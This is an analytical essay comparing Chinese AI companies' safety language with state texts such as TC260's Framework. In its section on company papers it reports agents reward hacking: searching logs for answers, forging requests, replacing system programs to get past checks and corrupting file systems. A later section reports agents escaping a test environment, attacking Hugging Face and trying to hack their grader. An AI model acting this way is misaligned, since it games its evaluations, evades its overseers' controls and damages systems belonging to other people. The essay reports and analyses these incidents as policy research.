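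He may also have been taking a small political risk. Thorbecke (2025) writes in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, a Bloomberg opinion column, that Beijing had spent years trying to bury the topic, which is too strong as a description of official documents because TC260 had just published its own gloomy prediction. Sheehan's account in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* is more useful. He finds that concern about AI and unemployment has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety. An official worried about public anxiety would be unlikely to want the country's most famous AI company to predict the end of human work, so Chen's forecast is better evidence of sincere belief than a safer statement would have been.

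### Researchers at a technical summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Its speakers included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who previously worked at OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is a translation of the transcript, cut to about half its length.

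The panel had four topics: how AI companies were diverging, what technical approach would come next, strategy for agents, and whether a Chinese company could lead the world. Safety wasn't one of them. Someone may have discussed it in the half of the discussion that ChinaTalk left out, but the choice of topics suggests the organisers didn't regard it as a main concern.

Tang came closest to the Framework's account of loss of control when he discussed self-awareness, which TC260 had listed in Framework 1.0 among the steps by which an AI might try to seize control from people. Tang instead listed it among the abilities that models still lacked. He said experts disagreed about whether a machine could have it, but he thought it was possible and worth exploring.

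The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the Chinese term Tang used is closer to "self-knowledge". One of his examples was a model that could explain why it had produced something and what its goals were, and TC260 also wants AI systems whose decisions people can understand. But Tang also said that AI might one day be conscious, and that computers' combined abilities might produce "superintelligence", which could exceed human abilities in some areas. He didn't present either as a danger. Although the official text came first in this case, Tang, who was speaking to other researchers, adopted neither its wording nor its view of the risk.

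Yao said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had already written 95% of the code for its own project and was therefore helping to improve itself. He considered AI self-improvement a gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Eight months later, TC260 wrote in Framework 3.0 that self-improvement had produced a "self-accelerating trend" and called for vigilance.

Yao, a company researcher, spoke about self-directed learning before TC260 did, but that doesn't mean he shaped the Framework. He said that people were discussing it in every café in Silicon Valley, and his main example was an American product, so the best explanation is that he and TC260 both learned of the trend from American companies. Yao was interested in what such a system could do, while TC260 was interested in whether people could still control it.

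Yang gave the summit's most direct answer to people who fear AI. Quoting a conversation with Kimi, his company's chatbot, he argued that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. The leaders' texts always pair development with security, but Yang's remark mentions only development. It resembles Li's 2023 warning about stagnation much more than anything the Politburo has published.

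The speakers also treated agents mainly as a business. When asked what would decide the future of agents, Tang named the value of the problems they solve, their cost and the speed of development. Yao said a weaker model fails at some tasks and users don't know which ones, so they must spend extra effort monitoring it. Yao presented these faults as a reason customers pay more for the best model, while TC260 would later classify faults in an agent's planning as a risk.

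The researchers and TC260 do agree that China is short of chips. Yao named the machines that print chips as a main bottleneck for China, and Lin estimated that American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Graylin and colleagues report that several people at Chinese AI companies connected the shortage to safety at WAIC in July 2026. They said the United States would let China have more computing power if it really cared about safety, because companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. TC260 doesn't make this argument in its entry on supply.

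In another discussion translated by ChinaTalk, ByteDance researcher Li Hang said that whether a company releases its models openly depends on its competitive position. He argued that the best company won't, and neither will the second-best if it wants to catch the leader, but the third and fourth might. The computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang said in the same discussion that both open and closed models raise safety problems. TC260 takes a similar position in Framework 3.0, but the point is too general to trace to a particular source.

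The table sets five of these remarks beside the nearest state text.

| Speaker | Remark | Nearest state text | Which came first | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Li, Baidu, June 2023 | Laws, institutional systems and ethics for AI's healthy development | The same three items, from Xi in October 2018 | State | Echo |
| Zhou Hongyi, 360, June 2023 | "Secure, reliable, controllable, easy to use, and universal" | "Safe, reliable and controllable", 2018 | State | Echo, with two words of his own |
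| Chen Deli, DeepSeek, November 2025 | AI could take over all remaining human work in 10 to 20 years | Demand for traditional labour will fall (Framework 2.0) | State, by under two months | Common worry, own forecast |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai, January 2026 | Machine self-awareness is worth exploring | Self-awareness as a step towards seizing control (Framework 1.0) | State | No echo |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent, January 2026 | Claude already helps to improve itself | A "self-accelerating trend" (Framework 3.0) | Company | Shared source |

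### Who has talked about loss of control

None of the company leaders and researchers in the sample used the term "loss of control" or warned that AI might escape human direction. Zhou came closest with the word "controllable", but he was listing qualities that customers want.

Officials and professors have been much more outspoken. MIRI quotes Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the United Nations Security Council in 2023 that AI might one day cause human extinction. It also quotes Andrew Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on WAIC, Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned at the conference in July 2025 that self-improving AI could get out of control. Even at AGI-Next, it was a professor, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who spoke in his closing remarks of the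 fear that AI may surpass people and become a "subject in its own right".

| Date | Who | Occasion | What they said about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador | UN Security Council | Risks beyond human control must not occur |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi, professor | UN Security Council | AI could cause human extinction |
| September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0 | AI might try to seize control from humans |
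| December 2024 | 17 companies | AIIA commitments | Companies will assess "uncontrollable elements" |
| June 2025 | Andrew Yao, professor | Remarks in the press | Intelligent models will deceive people |
| July 2025 | Zheng Nanning, professor | WAIC | Self-improving AI could escape control |
| 10 January 2026 | Zhang Bo, professor | AGI-Next | People fear that AI will surpass them |
| 30 January 2026 | Xi | Politburo study session | Guard against technology out of control |
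| 17 July 2026 | Xi | WAIC | Prevent loss of control as AI speeds up |

The only company entry in MIRI's memo comes from the pledge that CAICT drafted. MIRI was looking for statements by the government and prominent figures, so the lack of executives proves little by itself. But it is consistent with what people told Graylin in interviews at WAIC. They said that leading Chinese AI companies mostly treat safety as something the rules require rather than as research worth doing for its own sake, and that developers find the existing rules burdensome.

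Graylin also found that Chinese companies usually define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" rather than as a conscious or godlike machine. This may explain why a DeepSeek researcher warned about job losses and not about AI escaping human control. If AGI means a very good worker, the obvious danger is that human workers become unnecessary. Tang is an exception because he is interested in machine consciousness, but he discussed it as a scientific problem.

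The state and academic texts therefore came before anything comparable from these executives. The professors who gave the warnings work in an international field, and some also advise the government. An executive who discusses these risks now could have learned about them from Xi, TC260, a Chinese professor or a foreign paper.

Similar technical vocabulary can also come from a shared source. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT cites a list of ten critical weaknesses in language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international group of security specialists. Tencent's research institute had highlighted the same list in its own report. A Tencent executive and a CAICT official could therefore describe the same ten weaknesses without either copying the other.

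### What studies of company documents have measured

Several research teams have used larger samples to measure how closely Chinese companies' documents follow state priorities. The study closest to AI safety, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), checked DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies for 20 risk categories from CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI. Each company covered more than 90% of the categories, which would mean that neither missed more than one.

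That is a very close match in topics, not wording. The researchers sorted both the regulation and the company policies into their own categories, so a company could cover a category without using any of the regulation's words. The Interim Measures are also binding, so the result shows that two companies wrote policies about what the law requires. It can't show whether they would follow the voluntary Framework as closely, and TC260 published the Framework only after the study appeared.

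Companies seem to address AI risk much less thoroughly when nobody requires them to. *A Jarring Global AI Governance Deficit* (2026), a press release from the large Chinese fund manager ChinaAMC, describes a text analysis of sustainability reports for 2025 from the 50 companies in Shanghai's STAR 50 technology index.

| Subject | Companies that mention it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Data security, privacy or cybersecurity | 49 |
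| Science ethics in general | 48 |
| AI | 46 |
| AI ethics, responsible AI or AI risks | 11 |

The Shanghai exchange's reporting guidelines probably explain the first two figures, because they list data security and science ethics as topics for companies to report on, but have no separate topic for AI. The index also includes many chip and equipment makers, which may have little to say about the risks of language models. ChinaAMC adds that a parallel UNESCO study found similar gaps among companies worldwide. Still, only about a quarter of the companies that mentioned AI discussed its ethics or risks, even though official safety language about AI had been available for years.

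*Firms' Rhetorical Nationalism*, a study outside the AI field, found that nationalist rhetoric was rising in the annual reports of listed Chinese companies. It covers more than 41,000 reports from 2000 to 2020 and measures the share of each made up of words from a dictionary, with some words weighted more heavily. The dictionary covers national pride, hostility to foreigners, the goal of national revival and the part that companies should play in it. If an AI executive's speech sounds more patriotic than the company did ten years ago, the company may only be keeping up with others.

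A second method compares whole passages instead of counting words. *Policy perception of Chinese private firms and corporate investment efficiency* (Kong and Shi, 2024) applies a text-similarity index to the forward-looking parts of private listed companies' annual reports to measure how the companies perceive policy. The same approach could compare AI companies' reports with each edition of the Framework. A high score would not show whether a company was repeating the Framework or both texts had drawn on the same source.

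Neither method can distinguish a slogan from a commitment. *Slogans or Stance?* (2026) addresses this problem in public speeches by senior managers of state-owned enterprises and officials of a state regulator. It labels passages that invoke politics symbolically as "slogans" and separates them from passages with substance, but stresses that both have legitimate uses. Managers of state-owned companies have stronger reasons to use political language than the founder of a private company, so the balance in their speeches may not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek. The distinction is still useful for private companies. Li's sentence about laws and ethics would probably count as a slogan, while his request for a mechanism to correct errors has substance.

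None of these studies measures how closely AI companies follow the Framework's wording.

### Political caution or real agreement

An executive who uses official language may be protecting himself or may simply agree with it, and his wording is often the same either way. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a way to tell the two motives apart, at least for scientists. A prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction, whether he believes it or not. But experts have considerable room to say what they think when the leadership hasn't settled its position and the subject is within the limits of acceptable discussion.

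By this standard, the phrases from 2023 reveal very little, because the Party had settled on them five years earlier. Chen's forecast is more informative, because no official phrase required it and the government was still working out how to talk about jobs. The AGI-Next transcript is also evidence against the idea that fear decides everything these people say. Tang publicly called something a research goal that TC260 had listed as a danger, and Yang said that fear must not stop progress, without adding the usual clause about security.

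Logogram adds that some Chinese experts may talk about AI safety partly to join an international group of far-sighted scientists, a motive that has little to do with the Party. The same motive could apply to executives who want foreign customers, but it would make them more likely to talk about loss of control, and the executives in this sample did not.

Commercial interest explains more of the statements in this sample than caution about AI or agreement with the official texts. Li asked for tolerant regulation, Wu praised a target that would increase sales of cloud services, and the people Graylin met wanted more chips. Each could sincerely agree with the official text and still mention only the part that helped his company. An executive's choice of official phrase may therefore be better evidence of what he wants from the government than of his fears about AI.

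Xi warned about loss of control in a July 2026 speech, which makes later statements on the subject harder to interpret. An executive who now gives the same warning may only be agreeing with the general secretary.

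## Safety wording in company research papers, share prospectuses and model releases

In their 2026 research papers and model releases, Chinese companies mostly used the vocabulary of international AI research. Executives often talk about risk with officials in the audience, but their engineers write for other engineers, their lawyers for investors and their product teams for customers, none of whom expect official wording. A company that had learned to think about safety mainly from the state would probably still use the state's categories when writing for these readers.

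### Agents that cheat during training

The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that a DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang Wenfeng "bluntly warns" that agent behaviour can be untrustworthy. Liang is the last of the paper's more than a hundred authors. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about computer infrastructure. It describes the system on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, which gives each agent a sandbox where it can run commands and edit files. One unit of the system serves about three million sandboxes a day.

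The passage describes the sixth of seven properties that the system has to cope with, under the heading "Agent execution is untrustworthy". Agents may corrupt file systems, use up resources or disturb other work on the same machines. The seventh property is that training jobs get interrupted. Security engineers routinely call code untrusted when nobody has checked it. Thorbecke replaced "execution" with "behavior", which makes a design requirement sound more like a judgment of the agents.

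A later chapter is more worrying than the phrase she picked out. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For example, an agent repairing software is scored by a set of tests. If it finds the finished repair and copies it, which researchers call reward hacking, it still passes the tests, and training then reinforces searching for answers.

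DeepSeek's agents looked for leftover answers in log files, tried to forge requests from the user, and tried to replace a basic system program to get past checks. After DeepSeek restricted access to the files, one agent tried to read a protected file by swapping its contents with another file's. This corrupted the file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents scanned the network for copies of public code, or installed newer versions of software packages in case these already contained what they were supposed to write.

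Some of the damage was accidental. One agent crashed its operating system with an ordinary text search. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but attacked its own container.

In its model report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek writes that agents "frequently" attempt reward hacking or crash their environments. It gives no rate, but at three million sandboxes a day, even one attempt per 100,000 sandboxes would mean 30 a day. DeepSeek limits the files and network services each agent can reach and scores a crash as a failure. Huang and colleagues admit that such controls address only part of the problem.

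The DeepSeek paper takes the term "reward hacking" from research it cites, a 2016 article whose first author is Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and another from 2022. TC260 published its own heading for similar conduct, "behaviour deviates from expectations", in the same month as the DeepSeek paper. An agent that gets around safeguards to complete its task would fit that heading well, but the two texts share no distinctive phrase. DeepSeek could have noticed the problem without the cited research or TC260's text, because its own file system had gone down.

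This is partly because DeepSeek wrote both papers in English. An English paper cannot repeat a Chinese formulation word for word, and foreign engineers would not search for TC260's headings.

Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, also writes about reward hacking in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on its model. Its engineers caught agents fetching published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. The engineers turned these cases into training examples in which the reasoning corrects the error. They also used a "hack agent" to look for weaknesses in the training environments and fixed the ones it found. They repeated this until it found no more, though a more capable agent might still find some.

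Unfamiliar wording can also hide a subject from outsiders. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. DeepSeek, for example, trains its model to write training tasks, which it calls "task synthesis" in its report. One agent picks a software project and designs a task, a second builds the environment and removes traces of the solution, several more attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. TC260 would probably count this as part of the "self-accelerating trend" that it wants people to watch. Xiaomi uses the more direct term "self-improvement" in its report's subtitle.

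DeepSeek also published a more conventional safety evaluation with its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 reasoning model. The company rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that further training could weaken an open model's safeguards. The paper came out two days after Framework 2.0, in which TC260 first warned about open models. Journals take months to review a paper, so DeepSeek very probably wrote its warning without having seen TC260's. The 2026 model report has no comparable section. Its evaluation chapter covers performance, although anyone can download the model.

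### What a prospectus has to disclose

Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong law requires a prospectus to contain enough information for a reasonable person to judge the shares and the company's finances. Drafters of the risk factors therefore sort dangers by what they could cost. Z.ai had been on the US export blacklist since January 2025, and Disney and other Hollywood studios had sued MiniMax over copyright. Drafters would have to address facts like these regardless of what TC260 had written.

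Investors also care about a misbehaving agent, but mainly as a liability. DeepSeek would describe the agent that swapped two files as a case of reward hacking, and TC260 would say that its behaviour had deviated from expectations. In an invented example, a lawyer drafting a prospectus might write that "our products may act in unintended ways, which could expose us to claims and regulatory action". That wording probably follows stock-exchange practice, and it would apply almost as well to other products, such as lawnmowers.

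Anthropic went further in its prospectus and raised existential dangers with investors, as Thorbecke notes. The comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai and MiniMax, because they listed before the agent incidents of summer 2026 and Anthropic has made safety part of its public identity.

A warning about loss of control in a Hong Kong prospectus would be better evidence of real concern than the same warning in a speech, because listing rules don't require the phrase and a company gains little by frightening potential investors. The absence of a warning would be much weaker evidence of a lack of concern, since a lawyer may leave out a danger that looks remote or hard to price. Both companies listed eight months before Framework 3.0, so neither could have used the framework's entry on disobedient models as a template.

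### Two releases with limits on hacking

Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages. In a staged release, a developer gives some users access first and widens access later, to see how people use the model before everyone has it. This matters more for an open model because its developer can't take it back after release.

The practice appears to come more from foreign companies than from official Chinese guidance. American companies had already restricted access to models that were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, was nearly as good at this as Anthropic's Mythos, according to a note from the risk consultancy RANE, *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). TC260 published Framework 3.0, with its warnings about open models, four days after Concordia AI's report.

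The Chinese government could still have influenced the release in other ways. RANE's note, based on a Reuters report from July, describes meetings where officials and AI companies discussed export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. A company that expected to need a licence would have good reason to be careful. The Framework's wording doesn't show whether Z.ai was following American practice, preparing for Chinese rules, or both.

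When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company's stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

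K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. A similar version without Moonshot's limits on hacking scored 90.5%, and the previous model had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The limits therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model is still far better at hacking than the previous one.

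That result is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. The company promised not to push the frontier forward, and it can keep that promise while catching up with the frontier. Its limit rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. The Seoul thresholds are stricter because they depend on how much risk is tolerable.

Removing the data is still a sensible choice for an open model, because users can strip out refusals but would have to teach the model the missing skills. The British and American government institutes that test AI had examined the previous model, Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It did better than GLM-5.2 on the institutes' preliminary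 tests, so RANE's comparison with Mythos may hold for finding flaws but not for whole attacks.

Moonshot's method has a Chinese precedent in TC260's advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets. But developers abroad also filter training data, and "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" is the language of international debates about advanced models, not of TC260. Moonshot therefore most likely modelled its announcement on foreign examples, even if the policy also suited Beijing.

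The week before, China had proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft appeared too late to have determined the choice of training data, but the July meetings took place early enough to have done so. Concordia AI interprets the new controls as stopping short of ending open-weight releases, so Moonshot had a reason to show that an open release could be responsible.

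Customers may hear little of this. Moonshot's one-sentence summary of the launch on the Kimi website advertises coding, 3D modelling and financial research.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic outside assessment of what these companies publish. The institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven experts then graded the companies. Three of the nine are Chinese, and the table compares them with Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade.

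| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta. This is also the area closest to China's binding rules. The experts credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products. Some companies outside China also got low grades. xAI failed too, and the French company Mistral came last.

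None of the three had published a safety framework. The experts attributed their ratings on this largely to Chinese regulation, and described complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. The companies could fairly argue that a responsible firm obeys the government on content and personal data, where the rules are detailed, but a company that waits for binding rules on loss of control could wait a long time.

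The Index gives all three companies identically worded recommendations, which suggests that the experts had little material to distinguish them. Z.ai was again the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, but this doesn't seem to have helped it much, since it scored 0.88 overall and Alibaba scored 0.87.

An index built mainly on public documents can miss work that a company keeps private, such as the self-replication tests that DeepSeek has reportedly run. It can also miss evidence published in unexpected places, such as DeepSeek's most detailed account of misbehaving agents, which is in a paper about file systems and memory. That paper came out after the Index's evidence cutoff of 3 June 2026, as did GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Index has no grades for Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance.

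State bodies also publish findings about these models under headings that a foreign reader might skip. According to ChinAI, CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". A foreign safety researcher would more likely check a model's reasoning for signs of deception.

Changes inside a company are even harder to judge from outside. In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety, on the same level as its main model team and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its work as collecting, generating, cleaning and evaluating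 data for models. The "safety" in its name may be closer to the Framework's many entries on data than to its one entry on disobedient models.

Company staff also contribute to documents that their employers don't publish, which a search of the companies' own publications would miss. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from November, defines catastrophic risks as mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Its list of experts and contributors includes people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax. One of its two leaders, Zeng Yi, was also among the seven experts who graded companies for the Index. Some of the people listed may only have commented on a draft, and the report does not represent their employers' positions.

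## How Chinese officials and executives answered the American call to slow AI in September 2026

Research papers and prospectuses take months to write, so they reveal little about how quickly a company adopts a new official line. Statements made within a fortnight in September 2026 allow a test over a shorter period. Leading American executives called for slower AI development, the Chinese foreign ministry replied two days later, and a Chinese executive answered the same question three days after that. If Chinese executives simply echo the state, his answer should resemble the official one.

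### What Dario Amodei asked for

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet.

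His remedy, which he calls pacing, would let companies keep training models but make them take enough time to secure each one. In the first of three steps, outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the last step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon backed him.

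Amodei also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests, slammed as 'hostile'* (2026), he believed his measures against China would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. He was therefore asking China to cooperate on safety while hoping it would fall further behind.

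Global Times, a Party-run newspaper, made one of Amodei's remarks about China sound more flattering than it was. It reported that he had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, quotes him more fully as calling China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which ranks it first only among autocracies.

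### Two state texts on the same day

The first official reactions came on Sunday, 13 September. A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI security the same day. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Chen warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

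On Monday a Reuters journalist asked the foreign ministry about the call for a slowdown and about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, records a three-sentence reply. Guo said that AI was important for humanity's wellbeing and that everyone should promote its "open and inclusive development". He added that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

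Guo didn't say whether AI systems could escape human control or whether developers should slow down. Because the question covered both safety and rivalry, "fear-mongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China. The Associated Press treated his answer as a response to the proposed curbs on China, while Thorbecke took it as a dismissal of warnings about the technology. His other two terms, confrontation and vicious competition, fit the Associated Press's reading better.

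TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the same day. Its warnings about a "self-accelerating trend", and about models that left a test environment and broke into real systems, closely match Amodei's two reasons for alarm. TC260 and Amodei probably drew on the same source, since TC260 cites industry reports of such incidents and Amodei was writing about the same summer. TC260 can't have been answering him, because a long document with an English translation would have taken far more than two days to prepare.

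One part of the Chinese state had rejected an American warning on the same day that another part published a text describing several of the same risks. The two texts are compatible, because a government can accept that a danger is real and still object to a rival's plan for dealing with it. But an executive who echoed Guo would have accused the Americans of spreading fear and praised open, inclusive development, while one who echoed TC260 would have said that models already break rules to complete their tasks, that self-improvement needs close attention, and that developers should strengthen their tests and emergency controls.

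### Eric Xu's answer

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, took questions from journalists on 17 September at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026) reported his remarks that day. Huawei published its own record of the session on 5 October, and IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) gives, in Chinese, his answer to the American call to slow AI development.

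Xu said most Chinese models were open, so their progress was fairly transparent, whereas American companies had so much computing power that perhaps only they knew how complex their models were. The American companies might therefore see a kind of risk that Chinese developers could not. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, and might then share the Americans' view. But he said he had always believed in balancing AI development with managing its risks, and that AI had, at the very least, to do good and not evil.

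Xu's remark about balance comes closest to an official phrase, "equal weight on development and security", which state television used the same day in the headline of a report on Framework 3.0. But in the Chinese record Xu speaks of *kaifa*, which usually means developing a product, while the official phrase uses *fazhan*, development in the broad sense. He also spoke of managing risk, not of security. Executives all over the world say they want to balance progress and risk, so the similarity is weak evidence that he was echoing the official phrase.

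His remark about doing good also matches official language. Guo had called for "AI for good and for all" three days earlier, and the notice of Framework 3.0 carried by Xinhua says that AI should be directed towards good. But "AI for Good" is also the name of a United Nations summit, and almost any executive would say that AI should do good.

Xu's argument for speeding up fits neither state text. Guo favoured development because it benefits people, not because it would make Chinese companies encounter the dangers. The television report on Framework 3.0 had a heading about finding hidden risks as early as possible and repairing them in time, but under Xu's approach developers would find some risks only after building the models that cause them. Xu was also more generous to the Americans than Guo was, since he allowed that they might have seen something real.

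| | Foreign ministry, 14 September | Framework 3.0, 14 September | Eric Xu, 17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for alarm | "Fear-mongering", confrontation and competition | Incidents in industry reports | Perhaps risks that only American companies can perceive |
| How to develop AI | Openly and inclusively | With tests, monitoring and human control | Faster in China, but with balance |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Listed as a risk | Only "risk" in general |

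Xu's answer is evidence that executives don't always repeat the newest official line, because he had three days to learn the ministry's reply and didn't use it. Huawei published his answer 18 days later, so it wasn't a slip the company wanted to forget. But one answer can't show how often Chinese executives depart from the official line. Xu may also have more freedom than the founder of a small company, because Huawei is so important to China's chip industry.

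Huawei's business interests explain part of Xu's answer. The company is China's main domestic supplier of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models, and it has forecast as many as 900 billion active AI agents by 2035. A slowdown would hurt its business. But Xu also told reporters that Huawei couldn't make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand, so he wasn't simply looking for orders that week.

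### Other voices from Chinese industry

Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code at DeepSeek for running models on chips, had already given a less diplomatic reply in a personal blog post on 13 September. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates part of the post. Liu expected AI to write such code as well as he did within six months to a year. He kept working on it because he thought that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems and end his career anyway.

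That is an argument for a coordinated slowdown, since everyone in Liu's position would have to stop at once, but Liu didn't draw this conclusion. He wanted companies to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and wrote that Anthropic's control of it would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. According to Zhang, DeepSeek neither supported the post nor asked him to remove it, and several prominent Chinese media outlets covered it sympathetically.

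Liu and Guo both favoured openness, but Liu wrote first, so he can't have taken the idea from Guo's reply. Openness had been an official theme since at least the Action Plan of 2025, and it is also how DeepSeek competes with American companies. Liu's main fear, that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, differs from TC260's fear that people will lose control of AI. He also broke off a hopeful remark about communism because he was worried about the censors, which suggests he wasn't reciting an official position.

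Global Times echoed Guo much more clearly on 18 September in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real* (2026), which quoted Guo's sentence and used "Vicious competition" and "Promoting confrontation" as section headings. The newspaper accused the American executives of trying to protect their market dominance. Amodei's essay had appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had slowed its own work. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that the leading companies could afford compulsory tests and audits more easily than their smaller rivals could.

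These are reasonable grounds for doubting the executives' motives, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Anthropic's share sale has no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident offers better support for the Chinese case for open models. Hugging Face said it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

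Global Times had good reason to seek support from Chinese company leaders, but it describes the people it interviewed for the article as technology analysts. Press coverage from this fortnight includes Xu's response but none from the heads of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. This is weak evidence that they kept silent, because any of them could have replied in a Chinese interview, a social media post or a letter to staff. If they did say nothing, they missed an easy opportunity to repeat the ministry's position, and they may have wanted to stay out of a dispute between two governments.

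Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company Nvidia, told a conference that nobody in China talks about AI ending the world, according to IT之家's report on Xu. The warnings from Chinese professors and TC260 show that he is wrong about the country as a whole, but his description fits most of the company leaders whose remarks are on record.

### Common ground, limited experience or competition

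Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and Beijing, as The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports. He pointed to the new Framework's coverage of autonomous agents, cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. The two sides agree mostly on the risks and are further apart on remedies, because China has not proposed permanent outside monitors inside AI companies, although its standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties.

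The Oxford researcher Zilan Qian offers some support for Xu's view of what Chinese developers can see. She told the Wall Street Journal that progress was faster and closer to the frontier in the United States, so people at American labs "may see more dangerous things". *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan 2026) presents her remarks alongside Xu's. Qian also thinks the West underestimates Chinese work on self-improvement. The two views are compatible, because that work could be more advanced than the West assumes and still be behind American work.

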